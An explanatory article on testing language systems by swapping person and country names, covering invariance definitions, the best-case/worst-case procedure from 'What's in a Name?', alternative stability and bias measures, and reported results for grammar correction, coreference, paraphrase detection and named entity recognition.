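# Swapping person and country names to test the robustness of language systems

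## What is a name-swap test, and when should the answer stay the same?

A name-swap test checks whether a language system's output depends on names that are irrelevant to its task. The tester replaces every mention of a person or country in a text with another name of the same type, changes nothing else, and runs the system on both versions. The two outputs should match if the task doesn't depend on which person or country the text names. Researchers have run such tests on sentiment classifiers, grammar correctors and question-answering systems, and more recently on the large models behind chatbots.

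In *What's in a Name?* (2020), Balasubramanian and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology, Bombay, gave a grammar corrector a learner's sentence about countries such as Greece or Bulgaria, where "the econmoy relies merely on tourism". The corrector missed the misspelling but correctly left "relies" alone, because "economy" is singular. When they replaced only the country names, Greece with Oman and Bulgaria with Venezuela, the corrector changed "relies" to "rely". It should have left the verb alone both times, because the verb's form doesn't depend on which countries are named.

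A system's *prediction* is its output for a given input, such as the corrected sentence in the example, a label like "positive", or the answer to a question. A *named entity* is a person, place, organisation or similar thing named in a text. Models process text in *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. A common name is often a single token, but a rare one usually takes several. The corrector in the example is a *fine-tuned model*. Google first trained the model, BERT, on a large body of general text, and researchers then trained it further on 34,308 pairs of faulty and corrected sentences. A *large language model* is a general text-generating model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, that gets its task in a prompt.

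Researchers usually report results for tasks like grammar correction as an *F-score*, an accuracy measure from 0 to 100. It combines precision P (the percentage of the system's outputs that are right) with recall R (the percentage of the right answers that the system finds). The unweighted version is 2PR/(P + R). Grammar researchers prefer a variant, F0.5, that gives precision more weight, so a needless correction like "rely" lowers the score more than a missed error like "econmoy".

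*Invariance* is the requirement that the output stay the same after an irrelevant change. For a classifier, which returns a label, this means f(x′) = f(x), where f is the system, x is the text and x′ is the text after the swap. A grammar corrector returns a whole sentence, which will have Oman where it used to have Greece, so f(x′) should equal f(x) with the same names swapped in. Other systems return a score, and an exact match would be too strict, so Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, allow a small tolerance ε and require that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε.

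### From job applications to language systems

Social scientists were swapping names long before anyone tried it on software. British researchers had used matched job applications to study discrimination since about 1970. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan published the best-known American version, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, in 2004. They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Half had White-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and half had African-American-sounding names, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. The first group got about one callback for every 10 résumés, and the second about one for every 15. The researchers assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap.

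An employer, though, can't judge the same application twice without being influenced by the first reading. The experiment typically sent four different résumés to each advertisement, so it could compare averages but not two decisions about the same candidate. With software, a tester can run one text under fifty different names and compare the outputs directly.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, did roughly this with online comments. They took comments containing "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with a well-known person's name, and recorded how the scores of a sentiment model and a toxicity model changed. The toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. By contrast, the sentiment model rated the Rihanna sentence as more negative, at −0.60 against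 −0.30. It is hard to see what property of the two sentences could justify either gap.

The test also comes from a technique in software engineering. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a 1998 report posted online much later, proposed the technique for programs whose correct output the tester does not know. Somebody checking a sine function may not know the sine of 1.3 to ten decimal places, but they know that sin(x) and sin(π − x) must be equal. If the function returns different values for the two, it has a bug.

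*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language systems with a toolkit called CheckList, which has three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers ("The food is not poor" should not count as negative). An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, and most name swaps are tests of this kind. A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the output in a known way, such as adding "You are lame" to a tweet.

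For the invariance tests on names, Ribeiro and colleagues swapped names in tweets addressed to airlines, for example replacing San Jose with Denver or Sharon with Erin. They tested the commercial sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon as they stood in November 2019, along with two research models fine-tuned on film reviews, BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with longer pretraining on more text. A case counted as a failure only if the predicted sentiment changed and the model's probability moved by more than 0.1.

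| System | Failures when a place changed | Failures when a person changed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| Google | 20.8% | 15.1% |
| Amazon | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| BERT | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| RoBERTa | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Google's service gave a different answer for about one tweet in five when the place name was swapped. In all five systems, swapping place names caused more failures than swapping people's names.

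Nobody had labelled those tweets as positive or negative, and the test does not need labels. This makes it convenient, but it is also the test's main weakness. A failure does not show which of the two outputs was wrong, and both may be wrong even when the test passes. A classifier that answered "neutral" to everything would never fail. The three commercial services answered "neutral" to simple sentences such as "I am a black woman", and Ribeiro and colleagues decline to call them fair for that reason.

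### Testing robustness and detecting bias

Name swaps serve two purposes, which the literature does not always distinguish. In a robustness test, the tester checks whether the output changes at all when it should not. The names can come from one large pool, and it matters little whose they are. In a bias test, the tester checks whether the output shifts consistently in one direction when names associated with one gender, ethnicity or nationality replace names associated with another. This requires sorting the names into groups and comparing the results between them.

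Robustness to name swaps is different from equal average treatment of groups. Suppose a résumé classifier reverses its decision on one application in ten when the name changes, in either direction and regardless of whose name it is. It does badly on robustness, but it treats women's and men's names equally on average. Another classifier might subtract a point or two from every score when the applicant has a woman's name. This would seldom change a decision, so the classifier would look stable, but over thousands of applications it would still put women at a disadvantage.

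Much of the work on name swaps mixes testing for robustness with testing for bias. *BiasFinder* (Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) generates pairs of texts that differ only in a trait such as the gender of the person described, and counts a pair as evidence of bias whenever a sentiment system labels its two texts differently. But a system that gives Jake and Julia different labels may also give Jake and Peter different labels. In that case the pair has revealed fragility, which may have nothing to do with gender. CheckList separates the two purposes more clearly by putting name swaps under the handling of named entities and fairness under its own heading.

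Bias tests also require knowing which names go with which group, whereas a robustness test usually needs only a plausible name for a person of the right gender. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark suite known as HELM, includes first-name and surname swaps among its fairness tests. Its first-name list derives from a 1998 psychology study, and it uses US Census statistics to link names to groups. HELM cautions that these links shift as culture, immigration and law change, so a list that fits texts from one period may not fit texts from another. Ashley and Leslie, for instance, were once mainly men's names. Many people also change their surnames when they marry, which HELM acknowledges its method handles poorly. Even without these problems, a name is an imperfect sign of group membership.

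### Conditions for a fair swap

Large language models are now tested this way too. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) draws on CheckList to test models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collected 191 rules of the "this change should not matter" kind and related kinds, and ran 36 of them on three models and four tasks, for about 561,000 groups of tests. It identifies false alarms, cases that break a rule on paper although the system has done nothing wrong, as a major unsolved problem. The ambiguity of ordinary language makes false alarms hard to eliminate entirely, and a careless name swap produces many of them.

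To begin with, the new name has to be of the same type as the old one. How finely to draw the types depends on the task. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, sort first names into male, female and neutral, keep surnames separate, and distinguish countries from states and cities, so that only another city can replace Boston. (They also try random strings such as "Uqlcs" in place of names. That breaks the condition on purpose, to estimate how a model would cope with names from languages it has hardly met.)

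Even swapping names of the same type can produce a text that makes no sense. In an example from *What's in a Name?*, a learner writes about living in "Port-Said, Egypt", and the swap changes the country to China. The grammar corrector inserted an "and" only in the Egyptian version. The swap is still a fair test of grammar correction, because a false address can be grammatical, but a fact-checking system could reasonably give different answers for the two versions.

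The swap must also reach every mention. A newspaper article may introduce Chris Hill by his full name and afterwards call him Hill, and if only the first mention changes, the article will seem to be about two people. *What's in a Name?* replaces first names with first names and surnames with surnames throughout a document, and treats a lone name that could be either as a surname. When an input has several parts, all of them have to change together. Yan and colleagues rename the person in the passage, the question and the stored correct answer, and HELM likewise applies its swaps to the reference answer. Otherwise a system that correctly answered with the new name would get no credit. A randomly drawn name can also already belong to someone else in the text, which makes two people look like the same person.

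The pronouns must also agree with the new name. BiasFinder's example is a film review that mentions Jake "with all his knowledge of the great outdoors". To turn Jake into Julia, the program must find each word that refers back to the name and change "his" to "her" and "He" to "She". Finding all the expressions that refer to the same entity is called *coreference resolution*, and programs get it wrong often enough to matter. To avoid sentences such as "The man speaks to herself", Asyrofi and colleagues have the program fill all the related gaps in a text with words for one gender only. A tester interested only in robustness can avoid changing pronouns by replacing men's names with other men's names and women's with other women's, as *What's in a Name?* does. This also keeps the name as the only difference between the two texts. If the pronouns change too, the tester can't be sure which word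 caused a change in the output.

The programs that carry out these steps make mistakes. Yan and colleagues checked two steps of their procedure by hand on 30 examples per type of name. For people, the program picked out the right words to replace in 28 of the 30 examples and made the replacement properly in 26. Errors at that rate have little effect on an average over thousands of texts, but they matter when a tester wants to use one changed output as proof of a fault. *Dynaboard* (2021), which describes an online platform for evaluating language systems, notes that a first name may also be part of a phrase that refers to something well known. Changing "Taylor" in "Taylor Swift", for example, loses the reference to the singer. Rewriting can also falsify facts, as Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) acknowledge of their own method in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*.

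The last condition is that no part of the task's correct answer may depend on which people or places the text names.

### When the output ought to change

Sometimes the correct answer obviously depends on the name. England and Turkey have different populations, so a system that gave the same figure for both would be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues test both kinds of name swap in CheckList, using a task in which a system decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. If "Hillary Clinton" becomes "Nicole Perez" in both questions, the verdict should stay the same. If "Donald Trump" becomes "John Green" in only one of them, the questions are no longer duplicates and the verdict should change.

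Fine-tuned BERT failed 11.8% of the tests in which both names changed and 35.1% of those in which only one did. RoBERTa failed 9.4% and 30.1%. Both models therefore failed to react to a name that mattered about three times as often as they reacted to one that didn't. A model can evidently be both too sensitive to names and not sensitive enough, and training it simply to be less sensitive would make the second, larger problem worse.

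A name swap can be a fair test in one setting and an unfair one in another. Yan and colleagues contrast reading comprehension, where the system should answer from a given passage, with closed-book question answering, where it gets only the question and must rely on what it learned in training. If a novelist is renamed throughout a passage, a reading comprehension system asked who the novelist is should give the new name. But changing the novelist's name in a closed-book question about what the novelist wrote makes the old answer false.

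It is harder to say when the answer should stay the same if the names belong to famous people. Prabhakaran and colleagues admit that their assumption that it should stay the same fails for "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", which ought to get very different sentiment scores. They argue that a few such sentences do not spoil a trend measured over a whole collection of comments, provided the collection is varied enough. That seems right for most of their comments, which did not compare one person to another. But they also chose their names from a list of controversial personalities because such names are likely to carry associations, so a change in score is easier to find but somewhat harder to call a fault.

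Job titles raise a similar difficulty. Suppose an article mentions Obama in one sentence and "the President" in the next. A reader who knows who Obama is will connect the two. If an invented name replaces his, a human reader may miss the connection too, so a coreference system that drops the link is not necessarily wrong. The case is different when the text itself supplies the information. One of the documents in *What's in a Name?* has the phrase "Chris Hill our ambassador", followed by "he". After Chris Hill was changed to Sam Rusnock, the system labelled Sam Rusnock, the ambassador, as the same person as Speaker Gingrich, even though the text still stated the man's job and the new name gave no reason to link him to Gingrich.

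When a test swaps only a first name, whether the answer should stay the same depends largely on the surrounding words. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) measured the probabilities that GPT-2 XL, a text-generating model from 2019, assigned to the next word. It gave "Trump" a probability of 99.0% after "A new report from CNN says that Donald" and still gave it 34.1% after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald". Shwartz and colleagues regard the association as appropriate in news but out of place in ordinary conversation, so a tester has to consider the sentences as well as the names when deciding which swaps are fair.

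A name swap can leave a sentence grammatical but change who a pronoun could refer to. In "John told Mary that he was late", "he" is John. If Peter replaces Mary, "he" could be either man, so a coreference system may reasonably change its answer or become less confident. The answer may also need to change when one of the swapped words doubles as an insult. Garg and colleagues compare "That's so gay" with "That's so straight" and note that only the first is commonly used as an insult, so a toxicity classifier should not treat them alike. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that requiring equal scores could hurt the more vulnerable group. Their examples are words for identities, but names can work the same way. For example, "She's such a Karen" is an insult, unlike "She's such a Linda".

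Sensible people will disagree about some name swaps. Hardly anyone would dispute that "Sue's restaurant was to die for", an example from Qian and colleagues, is equally strong praise if the restaurant belongs to Yitong. Film reviews are less clear. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical system that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review, and its prediction changes when "Adam Sandler" is replaced with "Hugh Grant". The actor's name carries information about the film's genre, which may correlate with ratings. Someone who only wants accurate predictions might be happy to use that information, but someone who wants to know what the reviewer thought of the film would not.

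Veitch and colleagues define this formally. Let Z be the information that should not influence the prediction, and X(z) the text as it would have been had Z taken the value z. The system f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′. The disagreement is over what the tester should put into Z, which Veitch and colleagues leave to the analyst's judgement of the problem. A name swap is a rough version of this counterfactual because it changes only the name, while a review of a Hugh Grant film would differ from a review of an Adam Sandler film in many other words too.

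Grammar correction has about as few valid reasons as any task for the answer to change after a name swap, but there are some. "I live in Egypt" is correct and "I live in Netherlands" is not, so a corrector should add "the" after that swap. Swapping Oman and Venezuela should not change the correction, because neither name needs an article or affects whether "economy" should be plural.

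## How does the best-case and worst-case test work?

A single swap can miss a problem. If the researchers had replaced Greece and Bulgaria with Peru and Laos instead of Oman and Venezuela, the grammar corrector might not have changed "relies", and they would have seen nothing wrong. So *What's in a Name?* tries up to 50 names on each text and records how well the system does with the least and most favourable names for that text.

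The paper sets out the procedure as Algorithm 1. The tester supplies texts with their correct answers, a list of substitute names (the *replacement dictionary*), a scoring rule, and the number of names to try on each text (the *budget*, B). The algorithm then handles the texts one at a time:

1. It finds every mention of the name in the text.
2. It draws B substitutes at random from the dictionary.
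3. For each substitute, it rewrites the text, runs the system and scores the output against the correct answer.
4. It adds the lowest-scoring version to the *worst-case set* and the highest-scoring version to the *best-case set*.

The test builds a worst-case set and a best-case set, each with one version of every text. For each text x, the worst-case set contains the version with the lowest score M(f(xₙ), y) and the best-case set contains the version with the highest, where xₙ is x with the name n put in, f(xₙ) is the system's output, y is the correct answer and M is the scoring rule. The researchers then compute an ordinary F-score over each whole set and compare the two with the F-score on the original texts. A robust system should do about equally well on all three.

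They also report *stability*, the share of texts whose output stays the same under every name tried.

The test drew 50 names per text for grammar correction and coreference resolution, and 10 for question answering, a task that the workshop version of *What's in a Name?* leaves out. It used only texts that contain a suitable name. Of the 4,384 sentences in the grammar test set, 328 mentioned a person and 82 mentioned a country. At 50 draws per sentence, the person names alone meant running the corrector 16,400 times. Of the 348 coreference documents, 210 qualified. The draws were apparently made with replacement, so the same name could come up twice for one text. If so, 50 draws from a list of 58 countries give about 34 different countries on average.

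A mistake in finding the names would look like a mistake by the system. The researchers therefore ran an automatic name tagger from spaCy, a widely used language-processing library, and corrected its output by hand. For coreference, they used the documents' existing human annotations. Hand-checking is feasible for a few hundred texts. More recent work uses language models for part of the checking. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), which tests whether models can recognize mock politeness, had two models check its renamed scenes for consistency without seeing the correct answers. It dropped 17 of 525 questions because they had unresolved problems or depended on the names.

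For coreference, the researchers scored only the groups of expressions that include a mention of the renamed person. A long document may mention dozens of people, and the test renames only one, so a score for the whole document would barely change. This choice is sensible, but it makes the swings look larger than they would in a benchmark's usual overall score.

### Choosing the substitute names

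For person names, the researchers started with 4,018 female first names, 3,437 male first names and 151,670 surnames. They removed every name that occurred in the task's training data and made about 250 full names from the rest, a tiny sample of the more than one billion combinations possible with the original lists.

The paper does not give the source of its surnames. They probably came from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring Surnames from the Census 2000*, which has 151,671 entries, one more than the paper's list. It includes every surname that occurred at least 100 times in the census returns. Smith occurred 2,376,206 times, but in a plain random draw it is no more likely to be picked than a surname that occurred 100 times. That would explain why the paper's examples include surnames such as Rusnock, Bujalski and Rabaut.

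Removing the training names prevents the system from doing well simply because a substitute name appeared in the task's training data. The name may still not be new to the system, because BERT had already been trained on a great deal of general text. The removal also biases the comparison slightly, since only the original names can be familiar from the task's training data. Some of the difference in performance between the original and rewritten texts could therefore come from unfamiliarity.

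The dictionary had 58 country names that the paper calls "non-frequent". The label may refer to how often the countries appear in the training essays, since one of the paper's examples replaces Egypt with China, a common word in English.

The program kept the gender of the original name so that the pronouns would still fit. In coreference resolution, correct answers often link a name to a pronoun. In grammar correction, a system given a woman's name followed by "his" might change it to "her" and lose points for a defensible edit. The matching was not perfect, as one of the paper's examples swaps "Abigale" and "Injuin Joe" in a sentence that refers to the person as "he".

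In long documents, the program replaced first names with first names and surnames with surnames, so if "Chris Hill" became "Sam Rusnock", a later "Hill" became "Rusnock". Wrongly treating an ambiguous name such as "Jordan" as a surname did little harm, since newspapers often refer to people by surname alone.

TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for testing language systems with altered texts, uses a less careful method. It draws first names from a single list without regard to gender. By default, it also changes one mention at a time and treats a lone name as a first name. An article about Chris Hill might therefore keep his full name in the opening sentence and call him Maria further down. Users can switch on an option to replace all the mentions together. The defaults may be harmless for a one-line film review, but they would produce many false alarms in a coreference test.

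The benchmark suite HELM is closer to *What's in a Name?* in this respect. According to Stanford CRFM's *Perturbations*, the documentation for HELM's rewriting code, first-name swaps preserve gender by default, and the program picks a substitute at random when it can't determine the original name's gender.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester gives a grammar corrector three sentences about Anna, then tries four other women's names in each. A correction scores 1 if it is exactly right and 0 otherwise. The results are invented.

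| Learner's sentence | Anna (original) | Maria | Ingrid | Leila | Joyce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna go to work by bus." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Yesterday Anna buy a coat." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Anna has lived here since two years." | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the original name, the corrector gets two sentences out of three right, so its original score is 67%.

For the worst-case set, the algorithm takes the lowest score in each row, leaving out the original. The corrector handles the bus sentence with every name, but at least one name makes it fail on the coat sentence and at least one makes it fail on the two-years sentence, so the worst-case score is 1 out of 3, or 33%. Taking the highest score in each row gives a best-case score of 3 out of 3, or 100%.

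The average over all twelve rewritten sentences is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Stability is 33%, because only the bus sentence gets the same correction under every name. (The tester ignores the name itself when comparing corrections.)

The worst and best scores are 67 points apart, yet no name in the table is better or worse overall than any other. The corrector scores 67% with Maria in all three sentences, and the same with Ingrid, Leila or Joyce. The worst-case set gets its low score by using Maria for the two years and Ingrid for the coat, and the best-case set does the reverse. A wide gap between the two sets therefore means that the system's success on a particular text depends on which name is in it, not that some names are bad for the system in general.

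The average should be reported alongside the best and worst scores. To estimate it, the researchers made ten more copies of each test set, put randomly chosen names into each copy, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores. The mean and standard deviation are a better guide than the extremes to what a user would see when the people in their documents have other names.

### What the correct answers are needed for

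The algorithm needs the correct answers to build the best-case and worst-case sets, because it picks a version of each example based on whether the system's output was marked right or wrong. Keeping only the versions with the best results gives a higher score than the system would normally get, and keeping only those with the worst results gives a lower one. Nobody could obtain the best-case score in practice by swapping names, because they would already need to know the correct answers to choose the right names.

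The tester can measure stability without knowing the correct answers, because it only involves comparing the system's outputs with each other. It can also reveal changes that don't show up in the scores. Suppose the corrector got the sentence about the two years wrong under all five names, but sometimes left "since" in place and sometimes replaced it with "during". The best-case score would drop to 67% and the worst-case score would stay at 33%. Neither would show that the name had affected this sentence, but the sentence would still count as unstable.

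A text counts as unstable if even one name out of 50 changes the output, so the test doesn't distinguish it from a text where 49 names do.

### Other measures

*Dynaboard* describes a simpler measure, which swaps each name once and reports the share of predictions that don't change. Its name lists contain the 200 most frequent first names for each of four US racial and ethnic groups, plus some names from earlier research, and each substitute comes from a different group from the original. In the toy example, an average of 67% of outputs would survive one random swap, twice the stability figure of 33%, because the first figure describes a typical swap and the second covers all the swaps together. With only one draw per text, *Dynaboard*'s measure will miss a fragile text whenever that draw doesn't change the prediction.

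*Dynaboard* also describes the number of changed labels as "the difference in microaverage accuracy", but these are different measures. If Ingrid replaces Anna in the toy example, two of the three outputs change. One becomes wrong and the other becomes correct, so accuracy stays at 67% and the difference in accuracy is zero.

A system that ignores its input scores well on both stability and the share of unchanged predictions. On *Dynaboard*'s sentiment task, a baseline that always gave the most common label scored 100 for fairness, the measure that includes name swaps, and 36 for performance. FastText, a simple classifier that does use its input, scored 79 for fairness and 53 for performance. The baseline ranked slightly ahead of FastText overall, in a ranking that combines these scores with others such as speed and memory use. This is a good reason to report accuracy alongside stability.

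Prabhakaran and colleagues worked with systems that return a number, such as a toxicity score from 0 to 1. For each sentence, they calculated the range, which is the highest score minus the lowest across all the names tried, and the deviation, which is the standard deviation of those scores. They then averaged each measure over all sentences. If a comment scores 0.42, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.65 under four names, its range is 0.23 and its deviation is about 0.09. A single unusual name can make the range large because the range depends only on the highest and lowest scores, while the deviation depends on all four.

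These measures need no correct answers and can detect shifts too small to change a label. But they don't show whether a shift matters. If the cut-off for calling a comment toxic is 0.5, the comment above changes its label under one of the four names. If every score were 0.3 higher, the range would be the same, but all four versions would be labelled toxic. The measures also don't apply directly to a system that returns a corrected sentence.

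To deal with the cut-off, Prabhakaran and colleagues also compare the set of comments labelled toxic before the swap with the set labelled toxic after it. The distance between the two sets, A and B, is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, averaged over the names. Suppose a model labels 10 of 1,000 comments toxic before a swap and 10 after it, and 8 are in both sets. The distance is 1 − 8/12, or 0.33, although only four comments changed label. The formula leaves out comments that were non-toxic both times. This makes sense when toxic comments are rare, but it means the result is not a share of all comments.

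A fourth measure from the same paper keeps the direction of the change by averaging f(xₙ) − f(x) over all the comments for each name. It can show that a name tends to raise the toxicity score. However, it is a poor test of robustness, because a name that raises half the scores by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1 gets an average of zero.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* takes the worst case, as Algorithm 1 does. It applies a set of rewrites T₁, …, Tₖ to each text and computes

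(1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ M(f(Tⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ),

which means that it takes the lowest score for each text and averages these over all n texts. One of the rewrites always leaves the text as it was, so the result can never be higher than ordinary accuracy. Algorithm 1 has no such guarantee. If a system fails on the original text but succeeds under every substitute, Algorithm 1 counts a success in the worst-case set, and HELM counts a failure.

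HELM has no best case, so it can't show that a system would have done better with other names. Its fairness tests also combine name swaps with changes to dialect and gendered words, so a low worst-case score doesn't show that the names caused it. To find out, the tester has to look at the separate results for each kind of change.

Recent tests of large language models often use only one or two substitutes per text. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) has 341 pairs of school maths problems that differ only in the characters' names. It counts a "flip" when the model solves the original but fails on the renamed version, and ignores changes in the other direction. In the toy example, replacing Anna with Ingrid would count as one flip, even though the corrector gains as much on the two years as it loses on the coat. A flip count measures how often new names turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but it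 can't show whether they make the model worse overall.

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* instead renames all its characters in two different ways and reports the average accuracy of the two versions minus the original accuracy. It also presents the answer options in three different orders and takes the majority answer, to reduce the effect of order. This measure works well for detecting an overall loss of accuracy, and it avoids picking out extreme cases. But gains and losses cancel out, so in the toy example the result would be zero whichever two of the four names the tester chose.

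## How much did new names change the output of earlier language systems?

From about 2019 to 2022, researchers usually built a separate fine-tuned model for each language task, often starting from BERT or one of its variants. Most of the results below are about those models and are now historical. They show how large the effect of a new name was and how much it varied by task.

*What's in a Name?* ran its best-case and worst-case test on BERT models for three tasks. For grammar correction, it tested people's names and country names separately.

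| Task and names replaced | Texts | Original | Worst case | Best case | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction, people | 328 sentences | 50.93 | 36.51 | 58.32 | 75% |
| Grammar correction, countries | 82 sentences | 47.87 | 32.12 | 51.47 | 63.4% |
| Coreference resolution, people | 210 documents | 76.47 | 60.91 | 87.85 | 12.86% |
| Paraphrase detection, companies | 218 sentence pairs | 84.82 | 79.90 | 90.03 | 86.8% |

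The scores are F0.5 for grammar correction and ordinary F-scores for the other tasks. The gap between the worst and best cases is 22 points for grammar correction with people's names, 19 with country names, 27 for coreference resolution and 10 for paraphrase detection.

### Grammar correction

In three quarters of the sentences about people, the BERT corrector gave the same output with every name tried, so the 22-point gap comes entirely from the other 82 sentences. With country names, the gap comes from only 30 sentences.

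One learner wrote that Penny discovered something "and it go to tell it to his queen". The corrector changed "go" to "went", but when the researchers replaced Penny with Bujalski, the corrector no longer put the verb in the past tense. In another sentence, they replaced Abigale with Injuin Joe, and the corrector deleted the word "Injuin".

The worst names lowered the corrector's score more than the best names raised it. With people's names, the score fell by 14 points in the worst case and rose by 7 in the best. With country names, it fell by 16 and rose by 4. This suggests that when the name affected the result for a sentence, most names gave the better result. The corrector's familiarity with the original names may also explain part of the difference.

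The longer version of *What's in a Name?* also tests a corrector that writes out the whole corrected sentence and has a mechanism for copying words from the original, whereas the BERT corrector predicts an edit for each word of the input. The copying corrector scored 42.3 on the original sentences about people, 36.7 in the worst case and 45.24 in the best.

The researchers describe this as similar fragility, but the gap is less than 9 points, compared with 22 for the BERT corrector. The BERT corrector was almost 9 points more accurate than the other one with the original names, but in the worst case the two were about equally accurate (36.51 against 36.7).

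Irrelevant wording has also affected later correctors. *CoCoGEC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-4, a large language model from 2023, corrected a faulty sentence about "Discovery learning" by changing "least" to "most" and "facilitate" to "facilitating". When the same faulty phrase appeared in a longer passage about "Active participation", GPT-4 did not correct it. Its scores also fell when the researchers altered random words in test sentences, and fell further when they joined unrelated sentences. These changes go well beyond names, so they can't show how much a name swap alone would matter.

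### Paraphrase detection

A paraphrase detector decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. *What's in a Name?* calls this task "natural language inference", though that term usually means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers used pairs in which both sentences mention a company, and replaced the company's name with others from the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

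One pair of sentences describes an executive called Magner on a company's management committee. The detector correctly classified the sentences as paraphrases when the company was Facebook, but not when it was Microsoft. Another pair is about a company that changed its retirement benefits in 1997. In one sentence the workers accuse it of "reverse age discrimination", and in the other it "was sued". The detector correctly rejected this pair when the company was Goldman but accepted it when the company was Novell. The problem therefore isn't limited to obscure names, since Facebook and Microsoft must have appeared many times in BERT's general training data.

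The detector's answer changed for only about 29 of the 218 pairs under any of the names. This may be partly because the detector has just two possible answers. A small shift in its confidence usually leaves the answer unchanged, whereas a grammar corrector can change its output at any word.

### Coreference resolution

The BERT coreference system finds expressions that might refer to a person or thing, scores each one against the expressions before it, and links those that seem to match into groups.

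Chris Hill, the ambassador whom the researchers renamed Sam Rusnock, appears in a transcript of a discussion about China. A speaker cites a point Hill made, adds that Secretary Rice made it too, and says "Speaker Newt Gingrich" has weighed in on the debate. Later, someone says "with all due respect to Speaker Gingrich".

The system added this last mention of Gingrich to the ambassador's group only with the new name. The swap did not change Gingrich's name or the words around it, and the text still contained the correct match, the earlier mention of "Speaker Newt Gingrich".

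In another transcript, the system grouped "Arianna Huffington" with "you" and "I". After "Sydnie Rabaut" replaced her name, the system no longer produced this group. On average, a swap changed two groups per document, and in one document it changed almost 17.

Only 27 of the 210 documents kept the same groups under all 50 names. The remaining 87% may overstate how often a typical name changed the output, because a document counts as unstable if even one name changes any of its groups, and a long news transcript contains many groups.

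A year earlier, *Improving Generalization in Coreference Resolution via Adversarial Training* (Subramanian and Roth, 2019) reported a much smaller effect, using the same standard collection of documents but an older system that was not based on BERT. About 34% of the people and places named in the test documents also appeared in the training documents, so the system might have done well partly by remembering them.

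Subramanian and Roth replaced the names of people and non-country places with names that did not occur in the training documents. For example, Judy Muller became Sallie Kousonsavath, and Chicago became Machete. The system's F-score fell from 72.96 to 71.84.

A loss of one point across a whole test is compatible with large swings for particular people in particular documents, because the two tests measure different things. Subramanian and Roth drew one random substitute for each name instead of picking the worst and best of 50. They also scored every group in the documents, not just the renamed person's, and only about a quarter of the groups involve a named person or place.

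### Recognizing names

A named entity recognizer marks the names in a text and labels each one as a person, place, organisation or something else. The label for a person's name shouldn't depend on which person it is. If Ritwika Tomar replaces Hassan Abbas in the sentence "Defender Hassan Abbas rose to intercept", the label should still be "person".

Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, tested whether recognizers do equally well with names from different countries. For each of the 15 most populous countries, they collected 20 common first names and 10 common family names and matched them at random to make full names. They then replaced every person's name in a standard collection of English news articles with the same full name, such as John Smith, and measured the score. The correct label for each mention was still "person" after the swap. They did this for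 20 names per country and averaged the results.

They made a second, "difficult" set of American names, with Native American and African-American names and names that are also places or ordinary words, such as Madison and Brown. The table gives the average F-scores for some of the sets. The two older systems are neural networks from before BERT. One processes only whole words, and the other also processes individual letters.

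| Names | Older system, words only | Older system, words and letters | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
| United States, common | 98.2 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| India | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Nigeria | 94.1 | 96.8 | 93.8 |
| United States, difficult | 90.2 | 90.7 | 92.3 |
| Indonesia | 88.7 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Vietnam | 84.2 | 84.5 | 89.8 |

BERT did slightly better with common American names than with the original ones, and about 9 points worse with Vietnamese names than with American ones. Its precision stayed at about 98% for nearly every country, so it rarely mistook other words for people. But its recall fell from 99.7% with common American names to 84.2% with Vietnamese ones, which means it missed about one word in six of the Vietnamese names.

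BERT had the best score on the original articles but did worse than both older systems with Ethiopian, Nigerian and Philippine names. Some American names were also difficult, so a name's country of origin isn't the only thing that affects the scores.

Averages for a country can hide big differences between names. When one name was put into every article, the words-only system scored 62.5 with "Thien Thai" and 37.9 with "My On", though both are Vietnamese. It scored 37.8 with "Trinity Washington", from the difficult American set, and 98.8 with "Jose Mari Andrada", from the Philippines. Because each score covers every article, the system did poorly with "Trinity Washington" in general.

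Grammar correction seems to be different. In an appendix, *What's in a Name?* describes a search through about 5,000 first names for any that would make the BERT corrector fail on most sentences. The ten worst candidates lowered its score by only 1 to 1.5 points, and by 0.1 or 0.2 on a separate set of sentences. So the corrector's low worst-case score comes mostly from different names causing errors in different sentences.

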